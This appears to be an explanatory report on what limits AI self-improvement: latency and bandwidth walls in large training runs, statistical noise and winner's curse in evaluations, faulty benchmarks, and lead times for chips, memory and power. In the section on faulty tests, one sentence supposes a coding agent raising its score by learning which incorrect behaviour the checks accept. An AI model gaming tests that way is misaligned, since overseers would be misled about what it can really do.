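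The model combines this with a rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of computation. A run with 100 times the computation therefore has ten times the weights and ten times the text. If the batch size stays the same, the run takes ten times as many steps, and each step involves ten times the arithmetic. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs 100 times as many chips, each doing a tenth as much work per step. As each chip's share of a matrix shrinks, the chip spends more of its time waiting for memory and for other chips.

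Erdil and Schneider-Joseph let the batch grow slowly, with the sixth root of the computation, but they also expect larger models to have more layers, and the two effects nearly cancel out. In their simulation of H100s in groups of eight, utilisation (the share of a chip's possible arithmetic that it actually performs) falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain when a three-month run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 2.5 million H100s even at full rated speed. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia improved the H100's arithmetic more than its memory and network.

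More chips still help beyond this point, but each one adds less computation. When bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips provide roughly five times the computation.

### The latency wall

At a much larger scale, latency sets a limit that extra chips can't move at all. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives it in a few steps:

1. A model with N weights trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, this takes 20N/B gradient steps.
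2. Each step passes forwards and backwards through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, or 4L in sequence.
3. Each multiplication takes at least a time t, however many chips share it.

The whole run therefore takes at least

80NLt/B.

Epoch AI assumes a delay of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the size used for GPT-3. Under these assumptions, the largest model that can finish training in three months has about 400 trillion weights, and its training takes about 2 billion steps of roughly 4 milliseconds each. At 20 tokens per weight and six FLOP per weight per token, training a model with N weights takes 120N² FLOP, which puts the limit set by delay, called the latency wall, at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Keeping the chips busy as well makes each step about three times as long, so the limit for an efficient run is about nine times lower,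 near 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

By the same formula, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, would take at least two and a half hours even with unlimited chips, and one of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take at least about three days. Training takes up months of each round of improvement today because developers don't have enough chips to go faster, not because of latency.

### Which assumptions move the limits

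Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their closed-form estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The wall is proportional to the square of

(batch size × training time)/(layers × delay),

so halving the number of layers or training for six months would raise it fourfold. The point where utilisation falls is just as sensitive:

| Assumption | Size of run at which utilisation falls |
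|---|---|
| H100s in groups of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The fast links inside each group extended to all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Shorter delays and fast links together | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows as Zhang, Morwani and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch size grows as DeepSeek reported | 3 × 10³³ |

Shorter delays alone raise the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it twentyfold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold, because fixing only one problem leaves the other as a constraint. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that combination may be unrealistically optimistic. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant aspect of Nvidia's hardware.

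Batch size matters most, but there is little evidence about it. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, in which the critical batch size depended mainly on the amount of training data, not on the size of the model. Epoch AI gives their formula as 17.75 × D⁰·⁴⁷ tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 2,000 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a batch of about 280 million tokens, while later work by Shane Bergsma and colleagues implies 1.1 billion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments, but either batch would be much larger than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. In their most optimistic case, the latency wall rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year.

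Epoch AI's study of training up to 2030 puts the wall between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP, but its agreement with the estimate above is partly luck. One of the study's calculations allows a batch of 60 million tokens and a run of nine months, which alone would raise the wall about 2,000-fold. It also assumes more than three times the delay per layer, and its figures imply about 850 layers instead of 120. These last two differences largely offset the increase, giving 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

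The delay grows when a layer is too large for one group of chips, because a standard network combines results from different groups in stages. In Epoch AI's example with 16 groups, each multiplication takes about 50 microseconds and the wall drops to 7 × 10³⁰. Connecting every group directly to every other would avoid the extra stages but complicate the wiring.

Cost would probably stop developers before they reached the wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

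### How much of the delay is the speed of light?

Inside a data centre, little of the delay comes from the distance signals travel. A signal crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond, about a twentieth of the 9-microsecond delay in the model. About half of that delay comes from the chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured at least 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication on an A100, because the chip has to start the program, fetch the data and finish up. Most of the rest comes from network equipment. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Erdil explains that loading and unloading data adds a fixed delay at every connection.

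If the half microsecond that signals spend in fibre were the only delay, the latency wall would rise more than 300-fold, to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP. Engineers can't cut the delay that much with hardware like today's. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is perhaps the most that engineers could achieve, because the total delay would then be only a few times as long as a single read from main memory.

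The speed of light sets a minimum time for each exchange between chips, but no theorem sets a minimum number of sequential exchanges for training. A method that learned as much in a tenth as many steps would raise the latency wall 100-fold on the same hardware. The wall is therefore a limit of present technology and training methods.

### Larger groups and distant sites

Nvidia's more recent systems link 72 chips in a rack instead of eight, which brings them somewhat closer to the fast links in the table. Connections outside the rack have improved less. In the design that Epoch AI describes, each chip has the same 400-gigabit-per-second external connection as in an H100 server, although it does more than twice as much arithmetic.

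Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run up to late 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall when runs are about 40 times larger. If runs keep growing at the recent rate, by a factor of 4.2 a year, they would reach that size in early 2028.

Companies already train across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example and contrasts it with Grok 3, which xAI trained in one place. Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Lockwood notes in *multicluster training* that Nvidia has also begun to adapt its communication software to links between data centres.

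The delay between distant sites is mostly due to the speed of light, but training can tolerate it because the sites only need to exchange results once per step. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each site has a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. The model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With Bergsma and colleagues' batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps, so each step can take up to 4.8 seconds if the run is to finish in 100 days.

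After each step, the sites have to combine their results. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre, and the switches add less than 1 millisecond in total. Sending 72 trillion numbers takes longer, about 0.2 seconds over links that carry 6 petabits a second. The exchange lengthens training by less than 5%, even if the chips do nothing else until it finishes. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centres.

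The weak assumption is again the batch size. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were the limit here, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and the exchanges between sites could lengthen it by about 80%. Higher-bandwidth links could reduce this to about 9%, but no further, because signals take 24 milliseconds to travel through the fibre. Epoch AI also assumes that each site can keep its own chips busy. The run is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than twice the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect keeping chips busy to become difficult.

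Training over the public internet is much harder. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* gives about 60 megabits a second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, sending one 16-bit number for each weight of a 10-billion-weight model takes about 45 minutes. Projects such as INTELLECT-1, which trained a model of that size with contributors in many locations, reduce communication by having each participant take many training steps alone before sharing compressed results. Epoch AI finds that training of this kind is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade.

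### Long answers in reinforcement learning

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model covers pre-training, but developers now spend a growing share of their computation on reinforcement learning, in which the AI model attempts a problem repeatedly, a test scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI notes that this work is easier to run in parallel, since different sites can generate different attempts and share only the results and the updated weights.

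Each attempt, however, is one long sequence. At 48 tokens a second, a model needs 35 minutes to write 100,000 tokens. If training required 1,000 updates, each waiting for an attempt of that length, it would take 24 days no matter how many chips worked on other attempts. At 245 tokens a second, it would take less than five days. Larger batches would not shorten the training time, because they raise total output without speeding up any single attempt.

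Developers can keep the chips busy by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model wrote. But the model can't learn from an attempt until it is finished, and attempts written by a much older version are less useful for training. Speculative decoding and memory close to the processor could therefore speed up this kind of training considerably, though they do little for pre-training. Tasks that involve running programs or experiments take longer, because the model also has to wait for the results.

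## How much does noisy measurement slow the search for improvements?

A self-improving system that relies on tests instead of proofs has to work out whether a higher score reflects a better system or just luck. Noise slows the search more as the remaining improvements get smaller, because detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many test runs. More runs can overcome this noise, but they use scarce compute and can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

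### How many runs a small gain takes

Suppose a system succeeds on 50% of tasks, and a change raises this to 51%. If the true success rate is p, the rate measured over n runs has a standard error (its typical random error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 runs that is 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the gain.

Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, each version then needs about

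n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

independent runs, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For a rise from 50% to 51%, that is about 39,000 runs of each version. A rise to 55% takes only about 1,600.

Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, about 7,800 tasks are enough to detect the one-point gain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The questions also need to be independent. Miller found that DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, had a standard error three times as large as independent questions would give, so it was about as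 informative as 1,000 independent questions.

Many tests are much smaller than that. HumanEval, for example, has 164 coding problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that the difference between two models' scores on it must be at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

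Averaging repeated attempts works because a language model can give a different answer each time. Wang finds that in paired comparisons this variation usually matters more than the choice of questions. But repeated attempts take more compute, and they can't remove the error that comes from having a limited set of questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, answering each ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited attempts could not lower it below 6.6.

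### The luckiest of 100 candidates

A system that tests many changes and keeps the best one faces another problem. Suppose it tests 100 candidates on 500 tasks each, and all of them have a true success rate of 50%. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best candidate will appear

2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6

percentage points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. With 10,000 candidates, it would be 8.6 points.

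If some candidates really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this with a formula from animal breeding. If the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of s and the measurements have a standard error of e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

s²/(s² + e²).

The table applies this to 100 candidates whose true success rates are around 50%, with a standard deviation of one point. It assumes their errors are independent.

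| Tasks per candidate | Total runs | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 6.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 500,000 | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 50,000 | 5 million | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |

A perfect test would find a candidate 2.5 points better than average, so with 500 tasks the system loses about 60% of the possible gain to noise. If the true success rates varied by only a tenth of a point, the loss would be about 96%, and reducing it to 60% would take 100 times as many tasks. A system that has already found the large improvements therefore needs much bigger tests to keep capturing the same share of the possible gain.

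The system can save compute by retesting only the most promising candidates. If it takes the ten best after 500 tasks and tests each on 5,000 new ones, it uses 100,000 runs in total and ends up with a real lead of about 1.8 points. That is nearly as good as testing every candidate on 5,000 tasks, and it takes a fifth of the compute.

The tasks in the second test have to be new because the first scores are biased upwards. A held-out test is a set of tasks that played no part in the selection, so the winner's score on it is noisy but unbiased. Once the system uses those tasks to choose between candidates, the bias returns. Prolonged self-improvement therefore needs a supply of new tasks or a very large reserve of unused ones.

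### Selection in practice

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 questions used for selection, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

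For a small model learning to classify questions, the larger set also led to better instructions, with a held-out gain of 24.2 points instead of 13.7. The larger set made no clear difference on school maths problems. The bias was especially misleading when a model started with good instructions. On two tasks, selection with 16 questions suggested gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

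Requiring each improvement to be statistically significant didn't solve the problem. In Hu and Tang's experiments, this stricter rule rejected so many useful changes that the models lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on question classification. Measuring progress separately, by scoring the first and latest versions on 64 new questions, worked better. It took a tenth as many answers as the search and removed the bias, though the typical error was still 5.7 points. Hu and Tang tested only changes to instructions and make no claims about recursive self-improvement.

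The Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points, a gain that seems too large to be explained by luck alone. If it had chosen the best of 100 equally good agents using only 200 tasks, luck would have added about 9 points.

An AI system also has to decide how much of its budget to use for confirming results. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models 60 noisy measurements each to find a good protein in a simulation. On an artificial set of proteins, three models used 75% to 94% of their measurements for retests, while another used only 14% and often chose a protein it had measured once. All five chose worse proteins than a simple rule that used 24% for retests. On data from two real proteins, the best simple rules hardly retested, so the right amount of confirmation depends on the problem.

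The research agents in *AutoScientists* (2026) accept a gain immediately if it exceeds twice the standard deviation between repeated runs, and otherwise require a second run to confirm it. This saves compute, but if the old and new versions have each run only once, about 8% of changes with no real effect would pass the threshold by chance.

A more intelligent system could reduce the number of tests by proposing better changes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

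β + (1 − β)r.

When r is 1%, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds on 10.9% of its tests. A perfect agent succeeds on all of them, so it needs about one-ninth as many. Its advantage cannot exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which here is tenfold. This limit is not very restrictive unless the weaker agent is already fairly good, since a β of 0.001 would allow a thousandfold advantage. But Luuk assumes that one test is enough to show whether an idea works. In a noisy search, an idea worth one percentage point still takes thousands of runs to confirm, however intelligent the agent that proposed it.

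### The same recipe trained twice

Changing how a model is trained adds another source of noise, the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce models with different scores. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text, using three seeds for each. For models with a billion weights, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 points.

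Adding test questions does not reduce this variation between training runs. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point gain from a new training method would take about 63 complete runs with each method. Detecting a three-point gain would take seven per method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared single runs until its researchers varied the seed and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test.

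Scores can vary little between training runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three runs. Repeating the test on a trained model produced a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 competition maths problems, even though each score averaged 32 attempts per problem.

Large improvements are easy to confirm. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning training data using five seeds for each, and the worst run with the better method beat the best run with the other. But those models had only 400 million weights, and repeating larger runs quickly becomes too expensive. For *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained models with 3 billion weights on about a trillion tokens in total, and could afford three seeds for only their most important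 configuration.

A lucky training run can produce a model that really is better, but the luck doesn't carry over when a developer uses the same method to train the next model from scratch.

### Can small experiments predict large ones?

Developers avoid most of these costs by experimenting on small models. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well this works for choosing training data by comparing the 25 collections in pairs. In about 80% of comparisons, the collection that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at a billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

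Picking the better of two collections 80% of the time is enough for steady progress. If every pair differed in quality by the same amount, this would achieve 60% of the improvement that perfect choices make over guessing. The real loss is probably smaller, because mistakes are most likely when the two collections are almost equally good.

The choice of test makes a large difference. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, defines a test's signal as the spread of scores between different models and its noise as the variation in one model's score near the end of training. The study found that this variation was a good substitute for the variation between random seeds. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often developers would choose the right data using small models, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither measure was predictive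 alone.

Heineman and colleagues improved that ratio by measuring the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On one set of maths problems, this raised the accuracy of small models' choices from 51% to 90%. Small models get nearly all of these problems wrong, so counting correct answers barely distinguishes them, but the probability can still show which model is closer to the correct answer. Averaged over 30 tests, accuracy rose from 77% to 84%.

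The small models' learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, also affects how well their dataset rankings match those of large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that the two sets of rankings had a correlation below 0.75 at standard learning rates. Training the small models at much lower rates raised the correlation above 0.92.

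In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found predictable trends in models with as few as 4 million weights, but only after extensive tuning. The trend was too noisy to estimate with 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and estimating it accurately took 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings, so a developer who tunes too little can reject a good idea because the settings were bad. At the smallest size, each run took less than an hour on one chip, which makes thorough tuning practical.

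More small runs can't show that a result will hold at larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that checking this takes at least some larger experiments. A self-improving system could therefore do most of its search with small runs, but it would still need large runs to confirm what it found.

### When the test is wrong

Errors in a benchmark also limit how well it measures improvement. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench. At least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject some correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a system could write correct code every time and still lose up to 16 points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

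Advanced maths tests also contain errors. In 2026, Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Measurement errors that affect all candidates equally mostly make real differences look smaller. Errors do more harm when a search finds candidates that score well because of them. For example, a coding agent could raise its score by learning which incorrect behaviour the checks mark as correct, and a larger test with the same faults would only make that false gain look more certain.

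Removing bad questions can help more than adding new ones. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. Heineman and colleagues found that the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios were a better guide to choosing training data than the whole test. They suggest that a low ratio may also be a sign of faulty questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence.

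METR's estimates are imprecise for models that can complete long tasks. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Its original estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 METR said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but they are slow and expensive to create, partly because people have to work through them to find out how long they take.

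### The part of text that no model can predict

The formulas that predict a language model's performance contain a minimum error too. Lourie and colleagues use the common form

L = ε + ζ/pᵃ + η/dᵇ,

where L is the model's average loss when predicting text, p is its number of weights and d the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, but ε, the irreducible loss, stays the same. It is the part of the text that nobody could predict from what came before. For example, a perfect predictor that reads "the coin landed on" still can't know whether the next word is "heads" or "tails".

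DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated ε, the minimum loss, at 1.69 for its training text. Epoch AI researchers later reanalyzed the same results and got 1.82, so the constant is uncertain. By the original formula, the Chinchilla model has a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the minimum.

Language models could still have been far from their maximum ability in 2022 despite that small gap, because most of the loss comes from ordinary choices of wording, and the difficult steps in a proof make up a tiny share of all text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard deduction with two equally plausible outcomes. A model that learned to make the deduction perfectly would gain an important ability, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00007.

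The irreducible loss, ε, also applies only to predicting a given kind of text, so it sets no known limit on intelligence or self-improvement. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems can get a perfect score without being able to guess which words a particular author would choose.

### What more data can fix

Testing on more independent tasks reduces sampling error as far as a developer's resources allow, and testing on tasks that weren't used for selection removes the bias selection introduces. Only more training runs reduce the error from variation between seeds. More data of the same kind doesn't lower the irreducible loss, though extra context can make some text more predictable.

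Faulty tests are harder to fix because someone has to notice that the expected answer is wrong. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, and experts can do it for many coding problems by reviewing the tests again. As AI systems begin to solve problems that experts can't, experts will find it harder to tell whether a failed test is the system's mistake or their own.

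## How long does it take to make and power more chips?

A new AI chip usually takes more than a year to go from first design to a data centre. A new chip factory takes two to three years or more, and a large gas turbine ordered in the United States in late 2026 takes about six years. AI has sped up some of the design work, but there is little sign that it has shortened the wait for factories, memory or power. Most of these delays depend on queues, skilled labour, permits and past investment, so they limit how fast production can grow but don't set a firm ceiling on how many chips the world can make.

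### From a design to a working chip

Google designed, built and installed its first TPU in 15 months, which was unusually quick. Larger chips often take two or three years. Nvidia can still launch a new generation every year because its teams work on several at once, but this doesn't shorten the time each design takes.

At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to the factory. The factory then spends several weeks making masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2021 that processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Testing and packaging take about six more weeks.

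Very little of that time goes on printing. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers, and a recent model can expose about 220 wafers an hour. At that speed, printing 25 layers on one wafer takes under seven minutes. The rest of the time goes on hundreds of other steps, such as coating, etching, heating and inspection, and on waiting between them. In the simplest model of a queue, where wafers arrive at random and processing times also vary at random,

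average time at a machine = processing time/(1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At 80%, a wafer spends five times as long at the machine as its processing takes, and at 95% it spends 20 times as long. Real factories schedule their wafers, so their queues are shorter, but they face the same trade-off. The machines are so expensive that owners keep them busy. A factory can rush an urgent batch by moving it to the front of every queue, though it can't do this for all of them.

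Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it can't start until both are ready. The finished chips can then be installed quickly. In 2024, xAI began training a model 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

Even if AI reduced the design time to zero, an advanced chip would still take about six months to go from a finished layout to useful work. Davidson and colleagues note that factories can start printing a new design within weeks, but replacing the existing stock of chips takes much longer. They estimate that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months. A company could equip a single large training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the new chips.

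### Factories, data centres and power stations

John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States, the average had risen to 918 days by the 2010s. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, took about three and a half years to get its first Arizona factory into production, and blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment. An EUV machine typically arrives 12 to 18 months after it is ordered. ASML's newest and largest type then takes about six months to install, and installation can't begin until the factory's clean room is ready.

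A data centre can go up much faster. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines. Starting from bare ground takes longer. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began construction in June 2024. Six of its eight buildings were ready by September 2026, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around the start of November.

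The longest delays are in the power supply. In its 2024 study of AI training up to 2030, Epoch AI found that new US power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection. New transformers took up to two years to arrive, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete.

Epoch AI expected that developers could build gas plants in under two years, but gas turbines were easier to get at the time. The wait for a large turbine alone is now much longer. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The firm's latest figure for US deliveries is six years, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*. Smaller turbines take 18 to 36 months.

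| Step | Duration | Must wait for | What mainly sets the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a chip | about 1 to 3 years | – | skilled labour, checking for errors |
| Make the masks | several weeks | finished design | computation, machine throughput |
| Process the wafers | 12 to 20 weeks | masks | process physics, queues |
| Package and test | about 6 weeks | wafers and memory | machine throughput, memory supply |
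| Install the chips | 3 weeks or more | packaged chips, building, power | skilled labour |
| Build a chip factory | about 2 to 3.5 years | permits | skilled labour, permits, equipment |
| Make an EUV machine | 12 to 18 months | firm order | precision parts, skilled labour |
| Install an EUV machine | up to 6 months | clean room | skilled labour |
| Build a data centre | 4 to 29 months | site, permits | construction, equipment, power |
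| Get a transformer | up to 2 years | firm order | manufacturing capacity |
| Connect a power plant to the grid | about 5 years | application | queues, grid upgrades, permits |
| Build a transmission line | about 10 years | approved route | permits, local politics |
| Get a large gas turbine | 3 to 6 years | firm order | queues, precision casting, skilled labour |

The first five steps must happen one after another. A developer can start most of the others at the same time, so the total delay is closer to the longest of them than to their sum. Someone who already has a factory and spare power can make and install a new chip long before a rival who has to build both.

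Companies can shorten some of these delays by buying used turbines or converted aircraft engines, and cash.ch describes a busy market in both. One pair of used 14.5-megawatt turbines sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. Crusoe, the company building the Abilene campus, ordered 13 turbines based on aircraft engines, with a total capacity of 650 megawatts. But the supply of used machines is small, and analysts doubt it can make up for much of the shortage.

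### What AI has shortened so far

The best-known use of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. It works on placement, one of the NP-hard problems in chip design. A section of a chip contains some large blocks, mostly memory, and up to millions of tiny components. AlphaChip places the large blocks one at a time on a grid, and a conventional program fits the small components around them. The layout's score depends on estimated wire length and crowding, and AlphaChip learns to improve it through reinforcement learning.

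Google reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those its engineers made in weeks or months. The company has used it to design several generations of TPU. In the 2024 generation, Trillium, AlphaChip laid out 25 sections, using 6.2% less wire on average than experts' layouts.

Other researchers dispute that the method beats existing software. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reimplemented it and found that a commercial program and simulated annealing both usually did better. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method, tries random changes and keeps every one that improves the layout, along with some that make it worse, to avoid settling too early on a poor layout. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells competing software, argued that the *Nature* paper left out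 details needed to reproduce its results. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computation and had tested it on outdated designs. *Nature* investigated and published an addendum in 2024 but did not retract the paper.

Pre-training is the key issue because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. The San Diego comparison is good evidence against the version without pre-training, but weaker evidence against the one Google uses. Google's own results come from confidential TPU designs, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. AlphaChip is probably useful to Google, but it's unclear whether it is better than the best commercial software.

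More recent systems have done other parts of the work. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a TPU arithmetic circuit, and that Google would include the simpler version in a future chip. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that AI running on one chip now did it overnight. The start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* (2026) that its AI agent had turned a 219-word description into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. By the company's own comparison, the processor would perform about as well as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout follows the rules of an imaginary factory that universities use for research, so nobody can manufacture it as it stands.

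These are large savings on individual tasks, but they shorten a chip's development only if nothing slower is happening at the same time. If AlphaChip eliminated two months of layout work from a two-year project, the project would still take 22 months. Engineers spend much of the remaining time checking that the design works, because a mistake found after tape-out can add months while new masks and wafers are made.

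Computers have also sped up mask-making. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software could do the calculations for a mask overnight instead of in two weeks, although most of that gain came from running conventional calculations on faster chips. There is much less evidence of speedups in the slower steps. Participants in the turbine workshop that The Vanguard USA describes suggested better manufacturing data, predictive maintenance and 3D printing, but these were proposals, not measured reductions in waiting times.

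### What is scarce at the end of 2026

Memory is one of the tightest constraints. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to long-term customers. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, made the same forecast in August at the groundbreaking of a plant in Indiana (东方财富网, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* lists three new plants, from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, that should be completed or start production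 between late 2027 and 2028.

A memory maker has some reason to predict a long shortage, since the prediction encourages customers to sign contracts at high prices. Still, the forecast fits the construction times. SK Hynix doesn't seem to lack money. Ganglani reports that it made an operating profit of 83 trillion won in one quarter, about twice the minimum of 40 trillion won ($30 billion) it plans to invest in the whole year. But a factory ordered now would open in several years, when demand might have fallen. SK Hynix's shares had lost half their value since mid-2026, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow.

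Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck when Epoch AI examined chip supply in 2024. TSMC expected to package about 34,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and planned to increase this by 60% a year through 2026, which would bring it to about 87,000 a month. Packaging lines need complex equipment and trained staff, but packaging capacity has grown much faster than TSMC's total wafer capacity, which rose by 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so adding packaging capacity won't help much if that memory remains scarce.

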